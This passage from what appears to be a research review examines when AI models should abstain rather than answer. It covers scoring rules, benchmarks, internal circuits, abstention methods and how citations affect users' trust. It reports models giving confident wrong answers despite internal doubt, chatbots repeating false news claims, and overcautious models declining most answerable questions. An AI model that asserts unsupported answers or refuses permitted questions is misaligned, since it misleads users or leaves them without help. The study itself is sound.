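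| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 55% → 63% |

The check removes some correct answers from every model, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. For Gemini, it removed 10 correct answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions, which is worthwhile if the penalty for an error, $L$, is more than about half the value of a correct answer. For the other three models, the break-even value of $L$ is between about 0.2 and 0.4. $L$ is probably higher than that in most uses of a factual assistant.

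The next table shows the scores with an error penalty of 1, depending on whether the prompt stated the scoring rule.

| Model | Not stated | Not stated, with check | Stated | Stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped all four models even without the check. For Grok and Claude, it helped about as much as the check alone, and it requires one extra sentence instead of two extra runs of the model. Using both worked best for every model.

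When the prompt specified no penalty for errors, the check still raised accuracy slightly, for example from 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently favour the check, while ordinary accuracy scoring discourages it. But in the no-penalty condition they used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. Developers could also use that procedure to raise ordinary accuracy. A fairer conclusion is that a system needs information about the penalty to choose the right procedure.

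The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling a model the penalty therefore moves its behaviour in the right direction but does not make its confidence accurate.

The experiment shows that accuracy and penalised scores can give conflicting results for the same improvement. It doesn't measure how often such conflicts have affected developers' decisions, so premise 3 still rests mostly on plausibility.

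### AA-Omniscience and its two rankings

Artificial Analysis runs a public test that penalises errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without documents or search, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The current version has 3,000 questions, and its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

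If $c$ is the number of correct answers, $i$ the number of incorrect ones, $p$ the number of partly correct ones and $a$ the number of abstentions, the test reports

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The net score sets $L$ at 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. This threshold isn't in the prompt, so the test's rubric is only partly open.

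Two Claude models illustrate the threshold. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 67.2% accuracy and a 72.6% hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.1 on the older questions, against 65.4% and 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to 23.8% of all questions and Fable 5 to 22.0%. Correct and wrong answers were therefore both 1.8 percentage points higher for Fable 5.1. Its net score was the same as Fable 5's, as the rule predicts when extra answers are right half the time. If each wrong answer had subtracted 3 points, Fable 5 would have scored higher.

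The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves correct answers out of the denominator. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 led by net score in December 2026, with 67 points and 79% accuracy. Since the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and abstained or been partly right on the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 out of 21, or about 57%, although only about 13% of its answers were wrong, leaving aside those that were partly right.

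Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but the top three net scores, all at least 64 points, belong to versions of Fable 5.2. Carbon therefore answers at most about two thirds of the questions correctly. The table compares Fable with two illustrative models. One has Carbon's hallucination rate and an assumed accuracy of 60%. The other has an assumed accuracy of 5% and the 8% hallucination rate of LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model with the third-lowest rate.

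| Per 100 questions | Fable 5.2 | 4% rate, 60% accuracy | 8% rate, 5% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 60 | 5 |
| Wrong | 12 | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| Partly correct or abstained | 9 | 38.4 | 87.4 |
| Net score ($L = 1$) | 67 | 58 | −3 |
| Score if $L = 3$ | 43 | 55 | −18 |

Both rankings are valid because they measure different things. Fable gives more correct answers than the cautious model, but also far more false ones. With these figures, the cautious model is the better choice when the penalty for an error is more than about 1.8 times the credit for a correct answer.

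The tiny model does well on the hallucination rate because it rarely answers. A model that abstained on every question would score a perfect 0%. OpenAI suggests that judging when to abstain may also be easier for small models. For example, a model with no ability in Māori can abstain when it gets a question in Māori, while one with a little ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

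The net score is harder to exploit, but when the test was new, a model that never answered would have ranked fourth out of 36, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledged. Only three models had positive scores then, and the best had 4.8. The leader now has 67, so never answering is no longer an attractive strategy.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns something. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question per hundred instead of abstaining, its rate would rise from 57% (12 out of 21) to 60% (12 out of 20). In the Intelligence Index, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose about 0.14 for the higher hallucination rate. The index can therefore slightly penalise a strong model for giving a correct answer, which is the opposite of the flaw that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The net score avoids this problem by subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer.

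### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. According to OpenAI's 2025 post, the spec calls for models to express uncertainty or ask for clarification rather than give confident information that may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues summarise this guidance as ranking a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one.

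That ranking implies only that $L$ is greater than 0. It is compatible with a threshold of 1% or 99%, so two models could both follow it and still behave very differently.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude should be calibrated, acknowledging when it is uncertain or doesn't know and expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also treats excessive caution, such as needless caveats and vague answers, as a failure. It sets no numerical threshold for when Claude should answer.

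The constitution's standard leaves more room for a labelled guess. If the staff assistant says "probably 16 weeks, but I can't find the page, so please check", an error does less harm because the employee has a reason to check. Suppose the label lowers $L$ from 9 to 1. The threshold then falls from 90% to 50%, and some guesses that would be unacceptable as plain statements become acceptable. But a correct answer is worth less if she has to make the phone call anyway, so the label doesn't make every guess worthwhile.

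Published norms don't guarantee that a model will follow them. Fable 5.2 gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on more than half of the questions it failed to answer correctly in AA-Omniscience, a test designed to reward admitting ignorance. Some of those answers may have been reasonable guesses at a 50% confidence threshold, but the published scores don't include the model's confidence, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many.

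Since neither document sets a number and employees won't supply one, the company has to choose the threshold itself. It could write 90% into the system prompt for questions about leave, pay and contracts, and 50% for canteen hours. It should then score the model's answers to a hundred real questions with those penalties, because the SimpleQA results suggest that a model told to answer only when it is 90% sure will still answer too often.

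## How systems are made to abstain, and what it costs

Once the company has set a confidence threshold for answering questions about leave, it needs a way to make the assistant abstain below that threshold. Every known method also withholds some correct answers. If a method removes $c$ correct answers and $w$ wrong ones, it is worth using only when an error does more than $c/w$ times as much harm as a correct answer does good. This ratio is the number of correct answers lost per error avoided, and it varies a lot between methods and even between tests of the same method.

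### Alternatives to a plain answer

Saying only "I don't know" is full abstention. A model can also give a partial answer, which covers the part of the question it has evidence for, or a hedged answer, which gives a figure along with a reason to doubt it. It can ask a clarifying question or search further before replying. The table shows which response suits each version of the employee's question.

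| Context | Best response |
|---|---|
| (a) No document | A search, if the assistant has a search tool. Otherwise full abstention, with a pointer to the personnel department |
| (b) The right page | A plain answer |
| (c) The whole handbook | A plain answer. If the model misses the page at first, a keyword search of the handbook |
| (d) Last year's handbook | A hedged answer: 12 weeks last year, but the policy may have changed |
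| (e) How to apply for leave | A further search. If that fails, a partial answer that explains how to apply and abstains on the number of weeks |

None of the five needs a clarifying question, because only the documents are missing. If the handbook had different rules for birth and adoption, the assistant should ask which one applies to her. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog is prescribed 5 mg of Prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give. The right response is to ask what the dog weighs.

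Researchers disagree about which of these responses count as abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues include caveats and partial answers, so they would count the hedged reply in (d). Other tests accept only a fixed code or a reply that begins with the word "abstain", so they would count the same reply as an answer. Abstention rates from different tests are therefore hard to compare.

A hedge also has to be where the reader will see it. In the NPR and NewsGuard test of chatbots, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it. Huo reports that the chatbot said it had found no official confirmation, but not until the sixth paragraph. NPR did not count such replies as successful.

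### A default that familiar names switch off

Developers don't program the decision to abstain. Models learn their own strategies in training, and Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes these as inscrutable even to the developers. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced part of this decision in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model declines by default, and that "known entity" features suppress this default, according to the summary in *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*. (A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that researchers can link to something recognisable, in this case a familiar name.)

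A review with the same title as Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* explains how this mechanism can fail. The name Michael Jordan activates features that switch off the model's default of declining to answer, and the model knows a lot about him. The name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may also be familiar enough to switch off that default, even if the model doesn't know the fact requested. The model can then invent an answer instead of abstaining.

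Ferrando et al. (*Do I Know This Entity?*) tested such a mechanism by directly changing the model's internal activity. Pushing the activity in one direction made a model decline questions about people and things it knew. Pushing it the other way made the model invent details about unknown ones it would otherwise have declined to discuss. This is good evidence that the features cause the behaviour rather than just accompany it.

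The mechanism may also explain why models in the HalluHard side experiment often abstained on invented artworks and papers but guessed about obscure real ones. It suggests that the staff assistant is more likely to guess about leave policy at a famous employer than at an unknown one, because the company's name is familiar even though the policy isn't.

### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at questions that have no answer or lack the necessary evidence. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before the model writes its first token, they compare two scores:

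$$\Delta = z_{\text{commit}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

Here $z_{\text{abstain}}$ is the model's highest score for any token that typically begins an abstention, such as the first token of "Don't know", and $z_{\text{commit}}$ is its highest score for any other token. If $\Delta$ is positive, the model favours answering. On one unanswerable question, a small Qwen model had a $\Delta$ of 3.25, which made the best answering token about 26 times as likely as the best abstaining one. The sign of $\Delta$ matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

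The researchers looked for the parts of the model that determine $\Delta$ by attaching an adjustable gate to every attention head and every MLP layer (the other main type of component). They trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions while pushing all the gates either open or shut. Components whose gates stayed open despite the push to close promote answering, and those whose gates stayed shut despite the push to open promote abstention. Together, these components made up about 5% of a typical model. The answering components tend to be in earlier layers, and the abstaining ones act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision to answer.

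Amplifying either group changed the models' behaviour:

| | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Answering components amplified up to 3 times | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstaining components amplified up to 3 times | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Each change reduced one type of error and increased the other by about as much. Amplification changed how often the models answered, but not how well they distinguished questions they should answer from those they should decline.

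With much stronger amplification, the answering components almost eliminated needless abstention, while the abstaining components never eliminated unsupported answers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the abstention signal is inherently weaker. But they count every token outside a short list as an answer, so a model that produced nonsense under extreme amplification would also count as answering, which could explain part of the difference.

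Reading the components was more useful than amplifying them. The researchers trained a small separate network on the components' contributions to decide whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% when they used the sign of $\Delta$. Needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The published figures imply that answers to unanswerable questions fell much less, from about 30% to 25%. An existing detector that reads a model's full internal activity reached about 79%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on finding this particular circuit.

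Anthropic's account and this one differ on whether the tendency to answer or to decline comes first. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default unless familiarity overrides this, whereas in the ten open models the tendency to answer builds up first and abstention comes as a late correction. Both accounts could be right, since the models and questions were different. In both, the model's internal state contains information about whether it should answer, but its reply doesn't always reflect that information. The company can't use this information if it rents a commercial model, because it can't see the model's internal state.

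### Instructions and self-rated confidence

The easiest method is to tell the model when to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt that describes the situations in which a model shouldn't give a definite answer. It increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without causing much needless abstention, but they doubt that it improves the model's underlying judgement. The small models that Rayeed and colleagues tested kept answering from partial evidence despite an explicit instruction.

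The system can also ask the model how sure it is and abstain if its confidence is below a cut-off. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) tested a version with three prompts. The model first lists the pieces of information it needs to answer, then rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1. If the average is at least 0.9, it answers using the pieces that passed. Otherwise it abstains.

Şenol tested 11 models on the 817 multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. The method reduced wrong answers from 13.1% of all questions with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 8.9%. The models answered 87.6% of the questions, and their accuracy on those was 89.7%, up from 86.9% with ordinary reasoning. But about 69% of the abstentions were on questions that the same model had answered correctly with ordinary reasoning. Per 100 questions, the method lost about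 8.2 correct answers and avoided 4.2 wrong ones, or about two correct answers lost for each error avoided.

Abstaining lost far fewer correct answers per error avoided on 300 ordinary factual questions that five of the models answered in their own words. Wrong answers fell from 41.2% to 27.4%, while correct ones fell only from 58.8% to about 55.6%, a loss of about one correct answer for every four errors avoided. This trade-off is better when a model makes more mistakes, because a larger share of the answers it withholds would have been wrong.

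On TruthfulQA, eight of the 11 models scored between 89.0% and 89.2% when answering directly, including both GPT-5.5 and the old Mistral 7B. Models that differ so much in ability shouldn't score almost the same, so the scores probably depend more on something about the test than on what the models know.

Self-ratings are also usually too high and too similar to one another. In Şenol's test, every cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 gave nearly the same coverage, about 94%. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found in *RefusalBench* that models reported maximum confidence in more than 73% of their responses, although only 40–69% were right, so a cut-off could do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

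### Agreement between several answers

A model that doesn't know a fact often gives a different answer each time, which is why the two-answer check on SimpleQA reduced errors so well. Agreement between answers is much less useful for detecting that a question has no answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which samples several replies, groups them by meaning and measures how much they vary. It averaged only about 0.53 at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between different models scored about 0.67, and the researchers' own method scored 0.86.

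One likely reason is that a model's replies agree perfectly whether it says "I don't know" every time or repeats the same false answer. A company could therefore use agreement between replies to catch guesses about facts, but it would need another method to catch false premises and missing evidence.

### A separate gate with an adjustable cut-off

A gate is a separate check that decides whether the user gets to see the model's answer. Joren and colleagues built one that combines the sufficiency label with the model's confidence, which avoids abstaining every time the context is insufficient. It works in four steps:

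1. **Rate the answer.** For open models, they sample 20 answers and ask the model five times whether an answer is correct. The share of "correct" verdicts gives the confidence $p$. This takes too many queries for commercial models, so they ask those for their two most likely answers and a probability for each.
2. **Label the context.** A smaller model reads the retrieved text in chunks of 1,600 tokens. If any chunk is sufficient, the label $u$ is 1, otherwise 0. (This can miss cases where the necessary facts are in different chunks.)
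3. **Combine the two.** Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, learns from past questions how much weight each signal deserves. The estimated probability that the answer is not a hallucination has the form
$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 p + \beta_2 u)}}$$
where the $\beta$ values are the learned weights.
4. **Apply a cut-off.** The system gives the answer if $s$ is high enough and abstains if it isn't. Raising the cut-off lowers coverage and usually raises selective accuracy.

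Suppose the weights are −2, 3 and 1.5 (made-up values) and the cut-off is 0.7. An answer with 80% confidence scores 0.87 if the context is sufficient, so the user sees it. If the context is insufficient, it scores 0.60 and the system abstains. But an answer with 98% confidence scores 0.72 even with insufficient context, so the user still sees it. The gate therefore lets a model use what it learned in training when its confidence is very high.

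Joren and colleagues compared this method with a gate that used confidence alone. At the same coverage, adding the sufficiency label raised selective accuracy by more than 10% for Gemma 27B on HotPotQA when the gate was strict, and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. On Musique, the label did not help Gemma, and the label's weight in the regression was zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, so most of its answers were wrong whether or not the context was sufficient.

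The gate's main advantage is that it leaves the model unchanged. The company can use a strict cut-off for questions about pay and a loose one for questions about canteen hours without retraining anything. The gate needs past questions with known answers to learn its weights, and weights learned from Wikipedia questions may not suit a staff handbook.

### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

Developers can also train the model itself to abstain. Joren and colleagues trained a Mistral model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced some of the original answers. The results were mixed, and the trained models still hallucinated more often than they abstained.

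Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" a value $r$ that they varied. By the threshold rule, such a model should answer when

$$p > \frac{1+r}{2}$$

Researchers trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". The results are rounded percentages of the test questions.

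| $r$ | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The first row matches the rule's prediction. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at $r = -0.5$ a model never gains by abstaining. In the last row, Granite stopped answering altogether, although it had been right on about 71% of the few questions it still answered at $r = 0$. That is above the 65% threshold, so it would have scored higher by continuing to answer those questions.

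Although Qwen's result at $r = 0.3$ looks better, training lost about one correct answer for each wrong answer it avoided, or about 17 of each per 100 questions. Before training, with the same option to abstain, the model got 65% right and 27% wrong. At $r = 0$, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one, with 29 points against 38. This difference could be chance, since the test set had only around 100 questions, but it is no evidence that the training worked at that setting.

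On open-ended maths problems, rewarding abstention had no effect on Granite at first. The untrained model abstained on only 0.03% of the problems, and reinforcement learning can't strengthen a behaviour that almost never occurs. Jha and colleagues solved this by first training the model on examples where "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. The model then got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%.

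After the extra step, the model made half as many errors as the untrained model, but its accuracy was about 10 points lower. The model trained with rewards alone had answered 66% of questions correctly and 34% incorrectly. Compared with that model, the extra step avoided 8 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost 31 correct ones.

### Instruction, gate or both

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) compares four versions of the same system: one with no instruction, one with an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, one with a gate, and one with both the instruction and the gate. The gate averages three scores between 0 and 1 and blocks the answer if the average is below 0.45. The first score measures the agreement among three answers, the second measures how little the answer changes when the question is reworded, and the third is the share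 of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text.

The study has only 50 questions and uses three old models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o). The table gives the number of GPT-4o-mini's responses, out of ten, for four of the five question groups.

| | No instruction | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the text: answered correctly | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
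| Two sources conflict: answered anyway | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Related text without the answer: answered anyway | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| User demands a confident answer: answered anyway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the row on conflicting sources, the context contained two contradictory answers, and the model picked one and repeated it consistently. Its words appeared in the supplied text, so all three scores were high enough to pass. An answer can be grounded in one document while another contradicts it, and a gate that checks only for support won't detect the contradiction. If the staff assistant is given this year's and last year's handbooks without dates, this gate could let "12 weeks" through.

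A second test gave the models 100 questions with no supplied text and counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one. The score for words found in the text was always zero, so the gate acted much like a documents-only rule and blocked 98–100% of the answers. With the instruction alone, both GPT-4o models abstained on all 100 questions, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62.

Hintsanen concludes that neither the gate nor the instruction is enough by itself. For GPT-3.5-turbo, this holds only when the two tests are taken together, because the gate alone let through too many answers in the first and the instruction alone did so in the second. For the two newer models, the instruction alone did at least as well as the combination in both tests. Even GPT-3.5-turbo got only one more of the 50 questions right with both mechanisms than with the instruction alone.

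The combination's overall scores of 96–98% are also less impressive than they look, because abstention was the right response to 40 of the 50 questions. A system that never answered would score 80%, and the gate alone scored 76–82%.

### Too little abstention and too much

Larger tests show that models make two kinds of error, answering when they should abstain and abstaining when they should answer. AbstentionBench draws over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, missing details and outdated answers. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on it. Most did well on questions whose answers nobody knows, but not on the other kinds. Size hardly mattered, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

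These tests mostly revealed models answering when they shouldn't. RefusalBench is better at revealing over-abstention, because some of its questions have flaws so slight that a competent reader could still answer them. Muhamed and colleagues started with questions that the leading models answered correctly, then used 176 kinds of edit to introduce ambiguity, contradictions, missing facts and other problems. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of the answerable ones, a rate that would soon lead an employee to stop using it.

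Across models, the two errors had a correlation of −0.78, so models that rarely answered when they shouldn't have tended to decline more often when they should have answered. This resembles what happened when Nguyen and colleagues amplified parts of a model. Much of the difference between models seems to be in how willing they are to answer rather than how well they judge when to answer.

RefusalBench also requires the model to give the right reason for abstaining. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with one document, at 73.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with several, at 47.4%. Models often cited missing information when the real problem was something else, so these scores understate how often they correctly declined. But the reason matters to the user. An employee whose two handbook pages contradict each other needs to know that, because "the handbook doesn't cover this" would send her looking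 for a page she already has.

### Does reasoning training weaken abstention?

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were less likely to abstain when a question had no answer than the ordinary models developers had trained them from. Comparing each model with its original rules out most other differences. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, even on maths and science questions. Letting one of them reason for longer made its answers more accurate but left its abstention unchanged or worse.

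The written reasoning often expressed doubt, but the final answer was still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models fail to abstain even when they internally recognise that a problem is unsolvable.

The likely cause is that training rewarded only correct answers, which also made Zhang and colleagues' small search agent guess. Kirichenko and colleagues found supporting evidence in Tülu 3, a model family with published versions from each training stage. Abstention mostly improved during the earlier stages and got worse when the developers began rewarding verifiably correct answers.

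In other tests, reasoning did not consistently harm abstention. DeepSeek-R1, the best model on RefusalBench's harder set, is a reasoning model. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning changed its score by less than one point. Kirichenko and colleagues got mixed results when they varied how hard OpenAI's o1 reasoned. The problem seems to be training that gives no credit for abstaining, which developers can change. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

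### When chatbots stopped declining

Commercial chatbots show the trade-off on a larger scale. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten leading chatbots' responses in August 2024 and August 2025 to questions about false news stories. The last row is 100% minus the sum of the first two.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
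| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim | 51% | 65% |

The chatbots' non-answer rate fell by 31 percentage points, while their rate of corrections rose by 14 points and their rate of false claims rose by 17. By the threshold rule, this is an improvement only if an error does less than about 0.8 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The chatbots got worse if only false claims count as failures, but better if non-answers count too. NewsGuard (2025) reports a broader failure rate that includes both, and it fell from 49% to 35%.

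The "nearly doubles" in the title depends on which months are compared. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims only 20% of the time that month and gave no answer 5% of the time. If the comparison had ended in July, one month earlier, it would have shown far fewer non-answers and almost no increase in false claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a false-claim rate of just over 28% in January 2026.

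NewsGuard blames web search for the false claims. It argues that chatbots used to decline to answer because of their training cutoffs or because a topic was sensitive, but now repeat what they find on unreliable sites, some of them run by Russian influence operations. This is plausible, and the company gives examples, but the audit didn't test the same chatbots with and without search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers both gave the chatbots web access and made them decline less often that year. Either change could have increased the number of false claims.

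Perplexity's results are evidence that gaining web search doesn't fully explain the rise in repeated false claims. Perplexity was built around web search from the start, and it corrected every false claim in August 2024. A year later it repeated 47% of the false claims it was tested on, according to The Decoder. Something else must have changed, perhaps the stories in the test or the quality of the pages that Perplexity found.

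The audit's prompts are also harder than those in ordinary use, because some take the false story for granted or come from a simulated user who wants to spread it. In the July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, which used neutral and leading questions, six chatbots with web access corrected false stories about three-quarters of the time. Huo reports that Claude's sources included state-aligned media more often when it failed than when it succeeded. That fits NewsGuard's explanation, but it also suggests that the quality of the search results matters more than whether a chatbot can search.

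## How sources and stated uncertainty affect users' trust

Once the assistant has replied, the employee must decide whether to plan around "16 weeks" or phone the personnel department first. Citations, explanations and warnings help her decide only if they make her better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A cue that simply makes her more willing to accept answers can do harm.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

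Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people to rate an answer or a system. Reliance is a behaviour. The employee relies on an answer when she acts on it, whatever she thinks of the assistant in general. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones.

Users' trust can rise while their decisions get worse. Version B of the staff assistant from the first section answered 72 of 100 questions correctly and 28 wrongly. Suppose the company adds a link to every answer, and employees find the links reassuring but rarely open them.

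| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Right answers accepted, out of 72 | 54 (75%) | 63 (87.5%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 28 | 7 (25%) | 21 (75%) |
| Good decisions, out of 100 | 75 | 70 |

A good decision here means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. With the links, employees trust the assistant more and accept 84 answers instead of 61, but they make five fewer good decisions. A useful measure is the acceptance gap:

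$$\text{gap} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

The links reduce the gap from 50 points to 12.5. A user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all has a gap of zero, no matter how much she trusts the assistant.

Counting good decisions treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. The links add 9 right answers and 14 wrong ones, so if $L$ is again the harm from an error, they help overall only when $L$ is below 9/14, about 0.64. For questions about leave, $L$ is much higher.

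*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. When it was wrong, each extra point of trust was associated with about 31% lower odds of ending up with the right answer.

Trust ratings are also only weakly related to what people do. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) compared ratings with behaviour across 36,765 observations. Each additional point of trust was associated with about one second less on the task and 0.1 more clicks. Trust explained roughly 0.1% of the variation in either measure, so asking people about trust can't replace recording their behaviour.

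People can learn from experience how far to trust an assistant, but only if they find out whether its answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the assistant always argued for a wrong answer on the final question. In one comparison of roughly 100 people who had received feedback on the earlier questions, an assistant with a good record persuaded them to choose the wrong answer 67% of the time, significantly more often than one with a bad record. The assistant's record made no difference when people had received no feedback.

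People reasonably trusted the good assistant, but their trust made its occasional bad answer more harmful. To catch such an answer, they need a cue about that answer in particular.

### Citations and how often people open them

Ideally a citation is such a cue, because the employee can open the page and check. Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested how people respond to the number and relevance of citations in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025). In the study, 303 people each asked ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted GPT-4's short answers on a scale from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some people saw citations that a web search had found for the answer, while others saw random citations from other people's questions.

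Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers more when they had citations, and that one citation raised trust as much as five. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. But the effect was small. The published statistics imply that the number of citations explained about 0.7% of the variation in ratings.

Participants checked citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). This may overstate how many of the cited pages they read, because hovering over a citation was enough to show the web address. About 42% of participants who saw citations checked at least one, and those who saw five citations checked more often than those who saw one.

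Answers whose citations people checked also had lower trust ratings. People may be more likely to check an answer they already doubt, so this doesn't show that checking reduces trust. Ding and colleagues didn't record which answers were correct, so their experiment can't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

In surveys, people describe themselves as more careful. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least once a month. Nearly 95% said they verified answers some of the time, while 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. These replies are compatible with the 9.8% figure, because someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say they check some of the time.

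People may pay attention to references and still not notice invalid ones. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, people who received references spent more time on their first search task and clicked more. Their trust was no lower when that task contained invalid references, so the researchers found no evidence that anyone had noticed.

Checking sources seems to help the people who do it. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which verifying the sources made people better at judging when to rely on an answer, although they still accepted some wrong ones. The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed mostly preferred citations that showed the relevant excerpt next to the answer, because reading it takes less effort than opening a page. The company could show the sentence "Employees are entitled to 16 weeks of parental leave", with its date, directly under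 the staff assistant's reply.

### Telling users where an answer came from

A system can also describe the support for its answer in words. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers to 30 questions and asked which answer they trusted more. The better answer drew on relevant passages, while the other covered only part of the topic or came from the model's memory. The workers then judged the same pair again with one of three explanations: a list of supporting passages, a link from each statement to its source, or a note on what the answer left out.

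Workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. In 69 comparisons, the explanation moved a worker from the worse answer to the better one. Links from each statement did this in 27 comparisons, lists of passages in 23 and notes on coverage in 19. The rest of the gain presumably came from workers who had no preference at first.

This is a large change, but the explanations nearly revealed which answer was worse. In two of the three versions, the worse answer carried a notice that it had no traceable origin or no verifiable references. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to an accurate warning, which few real systems give. Ordinary citations are less reliable signals, since they may not support the claim, and a model may attach them to an answer it produced from memory.

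The sample is also smaller than the 300 comparisons suggest, because six workers who completed every set of questions supplied 180 of them. Workers only stated which answer they trusted and did not have to act on it. In their comments, some workers dismissed sources as irrelevant to subjective questions, and many preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or more practical.

### Explanations and displayed reasoning

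Many chatbots show some of the model's reasoning before the answer. This might help users notice mistakes, or it might just make the answer more convincing. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry that most participants couldn't solve. Each of the 125 participants judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgment.

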